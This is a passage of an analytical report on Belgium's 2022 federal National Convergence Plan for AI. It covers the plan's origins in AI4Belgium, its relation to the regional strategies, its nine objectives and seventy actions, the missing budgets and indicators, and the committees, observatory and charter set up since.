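# Belgium's 2022 National Convergence Plan for the Development of Artificial Intelligence

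## AI4Belgium, the federal ministries and the regions behind the plan

The Belgian federal government's National Convergence Plan for the Development of Artificial Intelligence (*Plan National de convergence pour le développement de l'intelligence artificielle*) sets out what the federal ministries intend to do about artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Ministers, the federal cabinet, approved it on 28 October 2022. It contains nine objectives, from trustworthy AI to health care and public services, and some seventy measures to pursue them. The plan is a policy document, not a law, so Parliament did not vote on it and it gives companies and citizens no rights or duties. *National convergence plan for the development of artificial intelligence*, a web page by BOSA, the federal ministry that coordinates the work, describes the objectives as matters the government "intends to focus on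 over the coming years".

Most countries that wrote an AI plan in those years called it a strategy. Belgium's federal government had a constitutional reason for choosing the more modest word "convergence" for its title.

### Who holds which powers

Belgium's federal state shares power with three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels-Capital) and three language communities (Dutch-, French- and German-speaking). The regions are responsible for economic development, so a small firm that wants a subsidy to try out machine learning normally applies to its region. They also award most grants for industrial research. The communities run the schools and fund the universities. The federal state is responsible for consumer protection, intellectual property, most of telecommunications, social security, its own administration and a limited research budget. The levels rank equally, so a federal law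 does not override a regional one in the region's own field, and a federal minister cannot give a regional minister instructions.

Much of what one would expect in a national AI strategy therefore lies outside the federal government's powers. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation who presented the plan, acknowledged this in the Chamber of Representatives in November 2022. Gilissen (2022), the committee's rapporteur, reports in *Avis sur la section 06* that Michel called an ambitious policy on digital talent necessary but said that education and training belong to the "federated entities", the usual Belgian term for the regions and communities together. Michel also complained that digitalisation and innovation suffer from a fragmented institutional model, and concluded that the federal level should pick the actions with the most effect rather than try to do everything.

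The Belgian federal government made the same concession in the plan's introduction, writing that AI could spread across the country only "in synergy" with the federated entities, whose governments had already approved ambitious AI plans and were carrying them out. The federal government could put its own measures alongside the regional ones and invite the regions to talk, but it could not merge their plans, redirect their money or set them targets.

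### The 2019 coalition and its billion

On the federal side, the plan's history begins in March 2019 with AI4Belgium. The name can mean a coalition of people and organisations, the strategy that coalition wrote, or a programme that now runs inside a ministry.

AI4Belgium began when Alexander De Croo, then deputy prime minister, and Philippe De Backer, minister for the digital agenda, asked about forty experts from universities, companies, start-ups and government for an AI plan, according to its launch announcement, *With Artificial Intelligence, we can improve our lives*. A survey by the polling firm Ipsos and the federal economics ministry, released with the announcement, found that seven in ten Belgians had heard of AI but almost half did not know what the term meant. On 19 March, Wery (2019) reported the creation of the "think tank" in *La Belgique a (enfin) un plan stratégique pour l'intelligence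 artificielle*. The "enfin" (at last) was fair, since the coalition itself admitted that many European countries had an AI strategy and Belgium did not.

The experts consulted more than a hundred people and wrote a strategy, published simply as AI 4 Belgium, with five chapters of recommendations:

- on skills, a "new learning deal", with a universal retraining programme for adults and algorithmic thinking from primary school onwards;
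- on data, an ethics committee, stronger open-data policies and an independent Belgian platform for sharing data;
- on business, a national AI hub, financial instruments that let small firms experiment, and a free online course to introduce one per cent of the population to AI;
- on research, a confederation of Belgian laboratories, a growth fund for start-ups, easier visas for foreign talent, and "sandboxes" in which selected projects could run under temporarily lighter legal constraints;
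- on public services, a central chief digital officer and a revolving fund for AI experiments, into which part of the gains would flow back.

The Convergence plan, published three and a half years later, includes several of these ideas, among them the sandboxes, an ethics committee and the phrase "learning deal", but not the proposed funding. AI 4 Belgium had asked for at least EUR 80 million a year, or about EUR 1 billion by 2030, based on other countries' spending per head. Finland had announced EUR 160 million over four years, France EUR 1.5 billion over four and Germany EUR 3 billion over seven. The Finnish sum is roughly EUR 7 per inhabitant per year, which for Belgium's population gives a little over EUR 80 million. The French and German sums are between EUR 5 and 6 per inhabitant, so the coalition had used the highest of its three European examples as the minimum. It still called for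 more boldness, with the United States and China in mind.

The Convergence plan calls the 2019 document the federal government's first AI strategy. In their preface to that document, however, the two ministers described it as a first milestone towards an official strategy and left it to the next government to make the recommendations concrete. Federal elections were two months away. After them Belgium went sixteen months without a new majority government, until De Croo, one of the two ministers, became prime minister in October 2020, with Michel as his state secretary. The document was a set of recommendations from outside experts to every level of government, commissioned by ministers at the end of their term, and it came with no budget. It was nevertheless submitted to the EU as Belgium's strategy under the Coordinated Plan on AI, which the European Commission had presented in December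 2018 to align national and European investments.

The account of who founded the coalition also changed. The plan's last chapter lists the Federal Public Service Policy and Support (FPS BOSA), the ministry for digital government, with five partners: the technology industry federation Agoria, the Brussels digital campus BeCentral, the technology hub The Beacon, the French-speaking network Réseau IA and BNVKI, the Benelux association for AI researchers. The membership list printed in 2019 includes Agoria and BeCentral, but also Google, Microsoft, IBM, the bank Belfius, the research centre imec, most of the large universities, and officials from the finance and economics ministries and from social security. FPS BOSA is not on that list, though three of its staff are among the people thanked at the back. The two lists need not conflict, since a ministry can launch an organisation to carry forward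 what a group of experts wrote. But AI4Belgium did change from a group advocating a policy that did not yet exist to one run by a ministry by 2022.

### The regional plans

The Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019) is a cabinet note dated 22 March 2019, the same week as the AI4Belgium launch. The federal experts were still asking for money, whereas the Flemish plan had a recurring budget of EUR 30 million a year, and the finance inspectorate had already given its opinion. The preparation had taken about a year. The consultancy PwC compared Flanders with other countries in the spring of 2018, and 130 people from government, research and business discussed the results that July.

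Flanders divided its money into three parts. About EUR 12.2 million was for strategic basic research, coordinated by imec, on four problems: data science that people can trust and act on, energy-efficient AI that runs on devices instead of in data centres, systems of many independent agents, and machines that communicate and reason in a human-like way. The Flemish ministers chose these because the large American and Chinese players were focused on other areas. Another EUR 15 million was to bring AI into companies through VLAIO, the region's agency for innovation and enterprise. The remaining EUR 4.8 million paid for training, public outreach and ethics, including EUR 750,000 for a knowledge centre on ethics and an online course meant to give 100,000 Flemings a basic knowledge of AI within three years. The Flemish government set up no new legal bodies and appointed a steering group of at most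 twelve people to oversee the work.

By 2024 the Flemish plan's own budget had grown to EUR 35 million. Total Flemish investment in AI that year was EUR 153.5 million, according to the country note on Belgium in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which is based on a survey and interviews. The EUR 118.5 million outside the plan was general research and innovation funding that happened to go to AI projects, most of it through VLAIO and the rest through the Research Foundation Flanders. The total is therefore comparable with another government's only if that government also counts such funding. An external evaluation in 2024 found that the plan's weak point was the transfer of research results to industry, the purpose of half its original budget.

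Wallonia's programme, DigitalWallonia4.ai, also dates from 2019 and is part of the region's general digital strategy. It aims to raise awareness of AI, increase its use in companies and public bodies, improve digital skills, and bring researchers and firms together. The Walloon digital agency coordinates it with 55 partners and publishes its indicators as open data. Under the Start IA scheme, a company gets 40 hours with an expert who reviews its activities and data to find projects where AI could be worthwhile. Another scheme, Tremplin IA, supports proofs of concept. In research, the OECD singles out TRAIL, an alliance of five universities and four research centres. Its project on trustworthy AI, ARIAC, has EUR 32 million for 2021 to 2026 and pays 107 researchers.

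Brussels came later and relies less on a single plan. The region made AI a priority in its 2021 innovation plan, emphasizing city problems such as mobility, energy use and public safety. Innoviris, the regional agency that funds research and innovation, has its own AI strategy for 2024 to 2029. FARI, an institute that the city's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking free universities founded together in 2021, coordinates some 300 researchers in AI, data and robotics. It is one of the few institutions covered here that routinely work across the language divide.

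Flanders and Wallonia were about three years ahead of the federal plan, and Flanders had a much larger budget for AI than the federal government. The OECD puts the federal AI Fund, which pays for applied research, at EUR 3 million a year.

### Approval in October 2022 and the reaction in parliament

Three members of the federal government put their names to the plan: Pierre-Yves Dermagne for the economy, Petra De Sutter for telecommunications and Michel for digitalisation. The short official notice, the SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Plan national de convergence pour le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), lists the nine objectives and announces a coordinating committee. It adds that each minister may take measures within his or her own powers to strengthen the plan, but does not require them to.

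The ministers presented the plan to the press as a way to reduce fragmentation. Each region had its own AI strategy, and the federal government wanted to align them and set common ambitions, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium unveils strategy to become 'major and reliable AI nation'*. De Sutter stressed responsible use, giving the example that algorithms must not discriminate by gender. Michel said the world AI market would grow from $60 billion in 2021 to $400 billion in 2028, and that Belgium should not miss this opportunity.

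The Chamber's economics committee got its first chance to comment a few weeks later, on 16 and 30 November, when it examined Michel's budget for 2023. The AI plan was one subject among many and drew polite but limited comment. Christophe Lacroix, a French-speaking Socialist, welcomed the plan and asked about its budget, next steps and timing. Vincent Scourneau, from Michel's own liberal party, said it would allow the federal level to open a dialogue with the federated entities, and asked for more detail on its content and calendar. Both men belonged to the governing majority, and the fact that they still had to ask these questions a month after the approval suggests that the plan lacked detail.

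The opposition was less enthusiastic. Katrien Houtmeyers of the Flemish nationalist N-VA counted the plan among the few things Michel had finished, and wondered whether the "important" sum promised for AI research was just the EUR 3 million from the year before. Gilissen, who wrote the committee's report and sat for the far-right Vlaams Belang, also wanted a figure, and a breakdown of the projects by region and community. The most substantial criticism came from Barbara Creemers of the Greens, a government party. She found little about cooperation within Belgium in Michel's policy note, although the regions had launched initiatives and held several of the relevant powers. She also asked for compulsory training in AI ethics for civil servants, a public register of AI applications, and impact assessments of the kind the Dutch had developed after their childcare benefits scandal.

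Michel answered that he had drawn up the plan on good terms with the federated entities and that its execution had begun when he took office, two years before its approval. He went through the nine objectives, supported full transparency about the algorithms in use, and promised to strengthen AI4Belgium's role in connecting the country's AI communities. He didn't give a sum or a date in this part of his reply.

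Michel also said in the debate that he noticed every day the lack of a continuous dialogue between the levels of government. He would soon propose an interministerial conference on digital affairs, a standing forum where federal and regional ministers could meet. The cabinet had thus approved the convergence plan before the ministers who would have to coordinate had such a forum. Also in the debate, Michel responded to the departure of Laurent Hublet, the director of BeCentral and a member of the 2019 coalition, who had just quit Digital Minds, Michel's group of expert advisers. Hublet complained that the digital strategy the group had drafted in February 2022 had been neither published nor carried out. Michel replied that one should hear the message and show ambition.

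### What the two federal ministries do

The plan's last chapter divides the work between two ministries. FPS BOSA coordinates the plan, monitors its budget and ensures that it fits with existing federal initiatives and, "as far as possible", with those of the regions. The AI4Belgium programme within FPS BOSA does most of the daily work, for which the federal government listed twelve tasks.

The programme's first task is to steer the execution of the plan. It must also act as an AI observatory for Belgium by carrying out studies, mapping who does what and following technical and economic trends abroad. It is the national contact point for AI4EU, a European platform for sharing AI tools and knowledge, and it collects the technical views of Belgian companies before the country takes a position in international bodies. The staff also keep a calendar of events, tell people about funding, run national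 working groups, introduce organisations such as hospitals and firms to people with the right skills, and look for joint projects with the federated entities. This work follows a model that innovation scholars call the "quadruple helix", in which universities, public bodies, companies and civil society work together. The coalition is supposed to bring these four groups together across regional borders while supporting each region's own strategy.

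The Federal Public Service Economy (FPS Economy) handles the harder legal work. It drafts rules for the digital economy and coordinates the Belgian position in EU negotiations, above all on the AI Act, the EU's AI regulation, which was still a proposal in 2022. It also protects consumers and oversees technical standards and intellectual property. Through the accreditation body BELAC, it decides which organisations are competent to certify products, which the government expected to become important once AI systems needed certificates. It runs programmes to help businesses digitalise and was preparing a strategy for the data economy. Nearly all of this was already the ministry's job, and the plan mainly adds an instruction to do it with AI in mind.

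Neither ministry received any authority over the regions, but an FPS BOSA official sits on the steering committee of the Walloon programme, according to the OECD. Each federated entity may also send a non-voting observer to the Orientation Committee that guides the federal plan.

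## The nine objectives and seventy lines of action

Since the federal government has no authority over the regions, the plan's value depends on what the federal ministries committed to do themselves. The plan is 58 pages long and has a chapter for each of the nine objectives. Each chapter begins with a few pages, mostly context, on why the subject matters, then lists the commitments under the heading *Axes d'action* (lines of action). Belga News Agency's *Belgium wants to become European leader in AI* put the number of lines of action at "around 70", and a count gives exactly 70.

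| Objective | Lines of action |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 |
| Competitiveness | 9 |
| Data economy and infrastructure | 7 |
| Health care | 7 |
| Mobility | 4 |
| Environment | 7 |
| Lifelong training | 7 |
| Public services | 12 |
| Total | 70 |

Belga News Agency also reported that the pharmaceutical and health sector would be the main focus, but in the table health has fewer lines of action than cybersecurity. Public services have the most, which makes sense because the federal government runs the federal administration and social security.

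### Trust and security

The chapter on trustworthy AI starts from the concern that people will not accept systems they cannot understand. AI can be opaque, and it can discriminate when its data under-represent women, ethnic minorities or older people. Even so, in a survey cited by the Belgian federal government, 94 per cent of Belgians viewed AI innovations in health and science positively, and 89 per cent welcomed the prospect of fewer human errors and accidents. Belgian institutions would have to adapt, because data protection and anti-discrimination law might not cover every new use of AI, and because the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, would require a national supervisory authority.

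The most specific of the nine lines is to adopt a governance framework for AI in the federal public services, including a committee to advise on its ethical use. The government set up such a committee in May 2024. Another line is to complete the national rules on AI, especially the ethical ones, while balancing protection with useful innovation. This line doesn't specify which laws to amend or which gaps to fill. The ministers also undertook to help implement the AI Act, which Belgium would have to do anyway once the EU adopted it.

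On cybersecurity, the government argued that defenders needed AI to detect malware and intrusions, because more than 20 billion devices were connected to the internet and human operators with simple rules could no longer defend systems of that complexity. It argued that AI systems also needed protection, because they process sensitive data and make important decisions. An attacker could interfere when the data come in, when developers train or update the model, or when the system produces its decision.

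The chapter's introduction proposes a common research programme for specialists in AI, security and privacy, possibly with shared infrastructure. The list of actions is weaker. It includes co-creation projects with universities but not the common programme. The only tangible output it includes is a map of AI applications for cybersecurity and of cybersecurity applications for AI. Most of the other lines concern coordination: consistent policies, international links, shared experience, and continued "synergies" between bodies such as the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the telecoms regulator and the data protection authority.

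### Companies and data

The chapter on competitiveness has the most urgent tone. The Belgian federal government wrote that China and the United States invest three or four times as much as the EU in AI research and innovation. It also cited a forecast that companies adopting AI early could double their cash flow by 2030, while those that never adopt it could lose 23 per cent. The obstacles for Belgian firms were a shortage of skilled people, the scale of reorganisation AI requires and, to a lesser extent, legal uncertainty.

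The share of these firms that already used AI is less clear than the chapter suggests. The government estimated it at 20 to 25 per cent and called this the European average, but the chapter opens with a 2020 European Commission study in which just over 40 per cent of European companies used at least one AI technology. The two figures cannot both be right unless they define use differently. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees a standard set of questions, and its figures for 2021 were about 10 per cent for Belgium and 8 per cent for the EU. Belgium was therefore close to the average, as the government believed, but its share was at most half the government's estimate.

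More than a third of Belgian firms used AI in 2025, according to *La Belgique parmi les leaders européens en matière d'IA*, a press release from SPF Economie, the federal economics ministry. That is a moderate rise from the plan's estimate, but more than triple Eurostat's. Small firms still lag far behind large ones, as the government had observed. Belga News Agency's *Belgium ranks among top 5 in Europe for AI use by businesses* puts AI use at just over 28 per cent among small firms and over 76 per cent among large ones.

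The nine lines of action on competitiveness include creating a framework for regulatory sandboxes, which has the most legal content of the nine. A company would run a pilot project in a controlled environment, in dialogue with the competent supervisor and under lower regulatory requirements, and could test its product on the real market. The government also wanted a partnership with the European Space Agency on using AI to process satellite images of the Earth, and a policy to keep top researchers from leaving for American or Chinese employers. It intended to expand BEL-SME, a scheme for joint projects between small firms in different regions, and the AI research funding of BELSPO, the federal science policy office.

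This chapter contains the only sum of money that the national plan attaches to a measure. In 2020 the SFPI, the federal state's investment company, drew up a plan recommending a fund for "deep tech", young companies that build on recent scientific research. The fund would have about EUR 75 million to invest, mainly in Belgium. (The Dutch version of the national plan, *Nationaal convergentieplan voor de ontwikkeling van artificiële intelligentie*, leaves out the "about".) At the centre of the fund would be a start-up studio, where projects would spend 18 to 24 months working out a viable business model. The fund would then support the resulting companies until ordinary investors took over. However, the corresponding line of action in the national plan only calls for stimulating deep-tech investment "in cooperation with" the SFPI, and mentions neither a fund nor an amount.

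The plan has a separate chapter on data because algorithms need large amounts of reliable, structured data from different sources, and much of it was confined to separate public and private databases. New EU laws were meant to make sharing easier and safer. The government's example was the planned health data agency, which would let researchers reuse medical records.

The most practical of the lines that follow would improve access to cloud services, either by bundling offers from selected providers or by using a framework agreement. Another would make government data easier to reuse through common standards and automated analysis. The government also wanted to "encourage" companies and research institutions to open their data and infrastructure to entrepreneurs, but proposed no incentive to do so.

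### Health, mobility and the environment

The health chapter contains the plan's largest claim, that Belgium can become the European centre for AI in health. The claim had some basis, since spending on research and development in the Belgian biotech and pharmaceutical sector had grown from EUR 1.9 billion in 2010 to more than EUR 5 billion in 2020. Hospitals also had to cope with ageing patients, chronic disease and epidemics. The federal government expected AI to help with diagnosis, waiting lists and stocks of medicines, but added that AI would never be self-sufficient in medicine. It also warned that doctors would accept these tools only if developers designed them around users' needs and liability for mistakes was settled.

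The lines of action on health care are unusually specific. All hospitals are to follow the FAIR guidelines, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They are also to adopt medical terminologies such as SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that lets one computer system process diagnoses recorded in another. The government wanted to work out new ways to finance and reimburse AI technologies with insurers and patient groups. It also wanted randomised clinical trials to test whether the tools benefit patients. It was more hesitant about supervision, saying it would "study" setting up a platform to review medical AI before use and monitor it afterwards, with a system for reporting incidents. Another line, on teaching digital health and AI in the basic training of doctors and nurses, is largely a matter for the communities.

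Mobility has the fewest lines of action. Worldwide demand for urban passenger transport was projected to more than double between 2015 and 2050, and Belgium had committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions outside the EU's carbon market by 35 per cent between 2005 and 2030. The government aimed to avoid unnecessary trips, shift others to cleaner modes of transport and improve the remaining vehicles. It cited an EU report from late 2020 which found that poor access to good data was holding back AI in transport.

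The main product of the four lines is a national vision for "mobility as a service", in which a traveller can plan and pay for a journey by train, bus and shared bicycle in one place. The government undertook to write this vision with the regions and to carry it out. It also planned to "explore" AI for road safety, for instance to detect traffic offences or predict where accidents will happen. The other two lines cover more efficient logistics and better use of mobility data.

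The Belgian federal government thought AI could both help and harm the environment. Better weather forecasts could help farmers use less fertiliser, image recognition could track changes in biodiversity from space, and better demand forecasts could help factories produce less waste. But training and running AI takes a lot of computing, and the government wrote that AI servers alone would consume 10 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. It introduced this figure with "on considère que" ("it is thought that"), without saying whose forecast it was.

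The government's forecast of ten per cent was almost six times too high, even if one counts every data centre as an AI data centre. Many of them mostly store files, stream video and run ordinary software. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026 in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. That is about 1.7 per cent of the roughly 28,000 terawatt-hours the world uses each year.

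If the government took the figure seriously, it had good reason to take drastic action on AI's energy use, yet none of the seven lines of action on the environment provides for measuring that use. Most aim to help industry find uses for AI that reduce its footprint, and one calls for more computing and storage capacity in Belgium so that researchers and firms can test their ideas without sending data abroad. The last is to ensure "in general" that using AI does not increase the ecological footprint. The government did not explain how that fits with building more data centres.

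### Training and public services

The training chapter is based on two forecasts. The McKinsey Global Institute expected 30 to 40 per cent of tasks to change in 60 per cent of occupations by 2030. *Be the change*, a Belgian study, forecast 310,000 new jobs by the same year, with about 30 per cent of the people in them needing at least the fundamentals of AI. The Belgian federal government accepted that schools and universities could not meet this demand. It also acknowledged that AI could replace many low-skilled workers, and that those who could not move to other tasks would need help changing occupation.

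The plan borrowed the "New Learning Deal" from the 2019 strategy, but the first line of action with that name is a series of workshops on the future of work, called Bright Mirrors. The large adult retraining programme appears only as an aim, to be pursued by "stimulating the market" for lifelong learning. More concretely, the government would identify the jobs most exposed to AI, so that people in them could be trained first, and set up an online marketplace where employers and AI specialists could find each other. Another line of action, that collective labour agreements "could" include provisions on basic AI skills, is effectively a suggestion to the employers and unions who negotiate them.

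In the chapter on public services, the government reported that 56 per cent of Belgian public-sector organisations had already introduced some AI. Social security was ahead of most of them. More than 3,000 professional users now exchange data and provide services through the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, a secure network that dates from the early 1990s. As a result, many people receive benefits without having to apply.

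Five of the twelve lines concern social protection and the labour market. The government would use AI to find people who do not claim what they are entitled to, detect new social needs sooner and give citizens better information. It would also prepare the data warehouse on the labour market and social protection for AI, so that policy could respond faster to trends. Under another of the five lines, it would use AI for "processing and checks" in the administration of benefits. Similar technology can be used to find families who have missed out on a benefit and to flag families as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Barbara Creemers had brought up in the Chamber, showed how badly automated checks can go wrong. The plan's safeguard is a general line on ethical, security and sustainability standards for public AI. Another line provides for informing citizens about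 the AI applications in the federal administration, but not for the public register that Creemers wanted.

### Which promises could be checked

Only a minority of the plan's seventy lines of action are concrete, although BOSA's website describes the plan as a set of "concrete action points". The lines vary a good deal in how easily an outsider could tell whether the government had carried them out.

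About a dozen lines name a specific output whose existence can be checked later. The ethics advisory committee is the clearest case, because a committee has members, a founding decision and perhaps published opinions. Other examples are the sandbox framework, the agreement with the European Space Agency, the cybersecurity map, the mobility vision, the Bright Mirrors workshops, the job marketplace and the hospital data standards, although checking the standards would mean going through the country's hospitals one by one. These lines would count as done even if the output had no effect, for example if the government published a mobility vision that nobody read.

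Half a dozen others commit the government only to studying a question. Besides the platform for medical AI, the subjects include the feasibility of tax measures for AI research, the potential of AI for road safety, and which jobs are most at risk. A published report would show that the work was done. But an official could also complete the action on the medical platform by studying it and advising against it in an internal memo, which would leave patients no better protected than before.

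The remaining fifty or so lines are encouragements or continuations of existing work. The aim to "demystify AI" for entrepreneurs is reasonable, but the government could have declared it met on the day the plan was approved, because open online courses such as *AI in Business* and a campaign called *Boost your SME with AI* already existed. It is also hard to see how a ministry could fail to "continue to develop synergies". The four lines on AI applications for social protection are slightly easier to check, since one can look for the applications, but they set no number or standard of quality, so a single chatbot might satisfy one of them.

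A few of the vaguest lines of action are also among the most important. Whether AI has increased Belgium's ecological footprint and whether the country keeps its best researchers are factual questions, but answering them requires a baseline from 2022, which the plan does not provide.

### No budget, deadlines or indicators

The plan has no overall budget, which complicates FPS BOSA's task of monitoring it. The lines of action also have no deadlines. The year 2030 appears several times, but only in forecasts or targets from other sources, such as the EU's aim that 75 per cent of companies should use cloud computing, big data or AI by then. The government set no Belgian targets for the number of companies using AI, people trained or public services improved, and it chose no indicators to track them.

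The plan does not assign each line of action to a ministry. A few lines mention an organisation, such as the SFPI or BELSPO, but most mention none. The health and mobility chapters do not name the federal ministries for health and mobility, and neither ministry has its own seat on the Orientation Committee. The committee could have made up for some of this, because its tasks include drawing up an annual work programme and approving an annual report. But it did not yet exist when the cabinet approved the plan, which was a list of intentions that left the committee to decide what would happen in which year.

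The federal plan is less precise than the regional plans, which were written under similar uncertainty. There can be good reasons for such looseness, as AI was changing quickly, the AI Act was still under negotiation, and three ministers from different parties had to agree on the text. Besides its annual budget, the Flemish plan has what the OECD describes as an AI barometer, run by the research centre ECOOM to follow developments. The OECD's only description of the federal plan is that it "draws up some overarching ambitions".

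The industry federation Agoria was harsher. *The lack of an AI strategy*, a Solutions Magazine article based on an interview with Agoria's chief executive, Bart Steukers, reported the complaint that the 2022 plan had never led to action, projects or investment budgets. The plan's text supports the complaint about budgets, but the claim that it never led to action is too strong, since the government did create the two committees it had promised. Agoria was also campaigning at the time for a new strategy with tax deductions for AI projects.

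The plan has no end date, so it has not expired. In February 2026 Vanessa Matz, by then the federal minister for digital affairs, spoke in BOSA's *EU AI Week 2026* (2026) of an update to the Convergence plan that sets nine strategic priorities.

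## Committees, rules and AI in the federal administration since 2022

The federal government did not set up the two committees it had promised until May 2024, a few weeks before the elections that ended its term. Its other commitments on administration and regulation, which include an AI observatory, ethical rules for the civil service and Belgium's part in applying the AI Act, took even longer.

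### The Orientation Committee

The Orientation Committee has twelve members. Six must be French-speaking and six Dutch-speaking, and no more than two thirds may be of the same gender.

| Represented on the committee | Seats |
|---|---|
| Ministers for digitalisation, the economy and telecommunications | 3 |
| FPS BOSA and FPS Economy | 2 |
| Universities | 2 |
| National Labour Council | 2 |
| Public social security institutions | 1 |
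| Telecoms regulator | 1 |
| Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 1 |
| Total | 12 |

Ministers, ministries and other federal bodies hold eight of the seats. Employers and trade unions are represented through the National Labour Council, where they jointly advise the government and conclude national agreements. Technology companies, hospitals, consumer groups and the data protection authority have no seat of their own, and the regions and communities can only observe.

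The director-general for digitalisation at FPS BOSA chairs the meetings of the body that approves the annual report. The ministry also coordinates the plan and runs the AI4Belgium programme. This is practical because FPS BOSA has the staff and the information, but the plan's governance chapter provides for no outside check. In Flanders, external evaluators regularly examine the regional plan.

The committee must meet at least three times a year. It is also supposed to be the single federal contact point for questions about AI, because the government wanted to avoid creating more bodies. If it needs other expertise for this role, it can form a subgroup that includes outsiders.

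According to the OECD, the government established the committee in May 2024, nineteen months after approving the plan. At three meetings a year, it could have met four or five times in that period and drawn up a first work programme. Belgium held elections on 9 June 2024 and the next government did not take office until February 2025, so for most of its first year the committee included representatives of outgoing ministers.

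The committee's membership is not quite clear. The OECD describes an advisory body of federal and regional authorities, universities, regulators and industry, which is broader than the list in the plan. The two may differ only in wording, if the OECD counted the regional observers as members and the employers on the National Labour Council as industry. Alternatively, the ministers may have widened the committee when they set it up. Under the plan, the three ministers appoint the members by a joint ministerial decree, so the text of that decree would show who they are.

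The plan requires an annual report but does not require anyone to publish it, and FPS BOSA's website does little to make up for this. The undated page *Artificial intelligence and emerging technologies* presents FPS BOSA as the coordinator of the committee, which the ministry calls the steering committee in English. But in March 2026, the ministry still wrote on its page about the plan that a steering committee "will be set up". That page is probably just out of date, but a citizen who looked up the plan there would not have learned that the committee existed or what it had decided.

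### An ethics committee for the administration

Parliament was already considering a federal ethics committee when the ministers wrote the plan. In the spring of 2022, the Chamber of Representatives had before it a resolution to create an independent advisory committee on data ethics. Those asked for an opinion included the telecoms regulator, BIPT (2022), legal scholars, the League for Human Rights, the data protection authority, AI4Belgium and Elon Musk. The proposal would have let members of parliament as well as ministers request advice.

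The government chose an ethics committee closer to the administration. On 7 July 2023 the Council of Ministers approved a draft royal decree to create a committee on the ethics of data and AI within FPS BOSA, according to news.belgium.be's *Création d'un comité consultatif d'éthique des données et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Federal services and members of the government can ask the committee for advice, and it can also take up subjects on its own initiative. The notice does not list Parliament among those who can request advice.

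The committee advises on AI, robotics and related technologies that the administration uses and that may significantly affect individuals or society. It could therefore examine an algorithm that selects benefit claims for inspection, but not one that a bank uses to score its customers. Its advice must have a scientific basis and can cover ethical, legal, social and environmental questions. The service that receives the advice does not have to follow it.

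The OECD calls the committee independent, and the committee's right to choose its own subjects supports that description. But it sits within the ministry that promotes AI across the federal administration, and services can ignore its advice. In its notice, the government mentioned no duty to publish the committee's opinions or to explain why a service had rejected one. Either duty would have given the committee more influence.

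The committee took another ten months to set up. FPS BOSA announced the appointment of its members, but any opinions they have given since are hard to find. That makes it harder to meet one of the government's three stated aims, which was to show citizens that the administration handles digital technology ethically. Confidential advice could in principle achieve the other two, which were to make civil servants more responsible and more aware of ethical questions.

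### The observatory and the map of projects

FPS BOSA now runs the AI observatory that the plan called for. According to the OECD, the observatory is meant to track how Belgium carries out its AI policy, compare the country with international benchmarks and make public bodies more accountable. Its material consists of maps of AI applications, start-ups, research initiatives and training programmes.

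FPS BOSA describes the observatory's work more modestly, as analysing trends in digital technology, following AI and blockchain projects in Belgium and developing tools such as maps. This work is useful, but it differs from tracking policy because a map of start-ups can show that a sector is growing but not whether a ministry has acted on its commitments.

The map of AI projects in the Belgian public sector comes closest to monitoring the plan. An organisation adds a project by filling in the form on FPS BOSA's *Add a project to the map of AI projects*, where it must state the level of government, the type of project, its current status and the objectives of the Convergence plan that the project serves. FPS BOSA can therefore count the projects under each of the nine objectives, which the plan itself did not provide for.

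The form also has fields for dates, subcontractors and the budget, and asks whether the system is a chatbot, uses generative AI or can act autonomously. None of this appears on the public map, which shows only the items marked with an asterisk on the form. Citizens can see that a project exists and how far along it is, but not what it costs or which company is building it.

The map's larger weakness is that participation is voluntary. FPS BOSA invites organisations to add their projects and leaves out any they declare confidential. Organisations would be especially likely to claim confidentiality for the systems that citizens have most reason to know about, such as those for detecting fraud. The map therefore falls well short of the public register that Barbara Creemers asked for in the Chamber in 2022, although it partly fulfils the plan's promise to inform citizens about federal AI applications.

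A rise in entries would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that public services were using more AI or only that more of them had heard about the form.

### What the administration has done with AI

In 2022 the Belgian federal government expected Smals, a non-profit organisation that provides IT to social security and health institutions, to do much of the practical work. Smals was already holding workshops to help these institutions find realistic uses for AI with the technology and data they had. Most of the government's examples were routine tasks, such as pre-filling forms, sorting documents, finding past decisions in similar cases and detecting anomalies.

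FPS BOSA has since added an AI expertise centre and an AI lab. It has also organised the Belgian events of EU AI Week since 2021, before the plan existed. For the 2026 edition (16 to 22 March), BOSA announced more than forty events around the country. A month beforehand, some 2,700 people had registered for those held at the ministry. A three-day hackathon brought in 120 participants, in twelve teams, to design AI agents for administrative work. The proposed tasks included preparing public tenders, indexing documents and sending requests to the right department. The agents had to run on local infrastructure.

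The plan names hackathons as one way to encourage experiments in public services, and the agents built by the twelve teams are a visible result. It matters more to the administration whether any of those agents ended up in daily use.

### The charter for responsible use

The charter is the main attempt to put the plan's promised ethical standards for public AI in writing, although the word "charter" does not appear among the plan's lines of action.

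AI4Belgium's working group on ethics and law drafted the text, and a version dates from 2023. FPS BOSA then held a public consultation. The High Council for the Self-Employed and SMEs, which advises the government on behalf of small businesses, issued an urgent opinion on 29 March 2024. According to the opinion (CSIPME, 2024), the draft contains an introduction, commitments that authorities must respect when they use AI systems, and several measures for putting those commitments into practice. A second CSIPME document records that the council also dealt with the draft at its plenary assembly on 14 May. The council's interest is understandable, because small firms that sell software to the administration would probably have to help their clients meet the commitments.

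A public service that signs such a charter accepts duties for its own conduct. But a charter is not a law, and a citizen harmed by a bad automated decision would normally have to rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law or the AI Act. The charter's value depends largely on the implementing measures, since most authorities would agree that they should use AI responsibly.

The OECD surveyed Belgium in 2024 and listed the federal charter as still under development. By February 2026, according to BOSA, Vanessa Matz, the minister for digital affairs, was citing it as one of the foundations of Belgian AI policy, alongside the AI Act and the Convergence plan. She spoke of it as an existing text but did not say which services had signed it.

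### The AI Act and the missing sandbox

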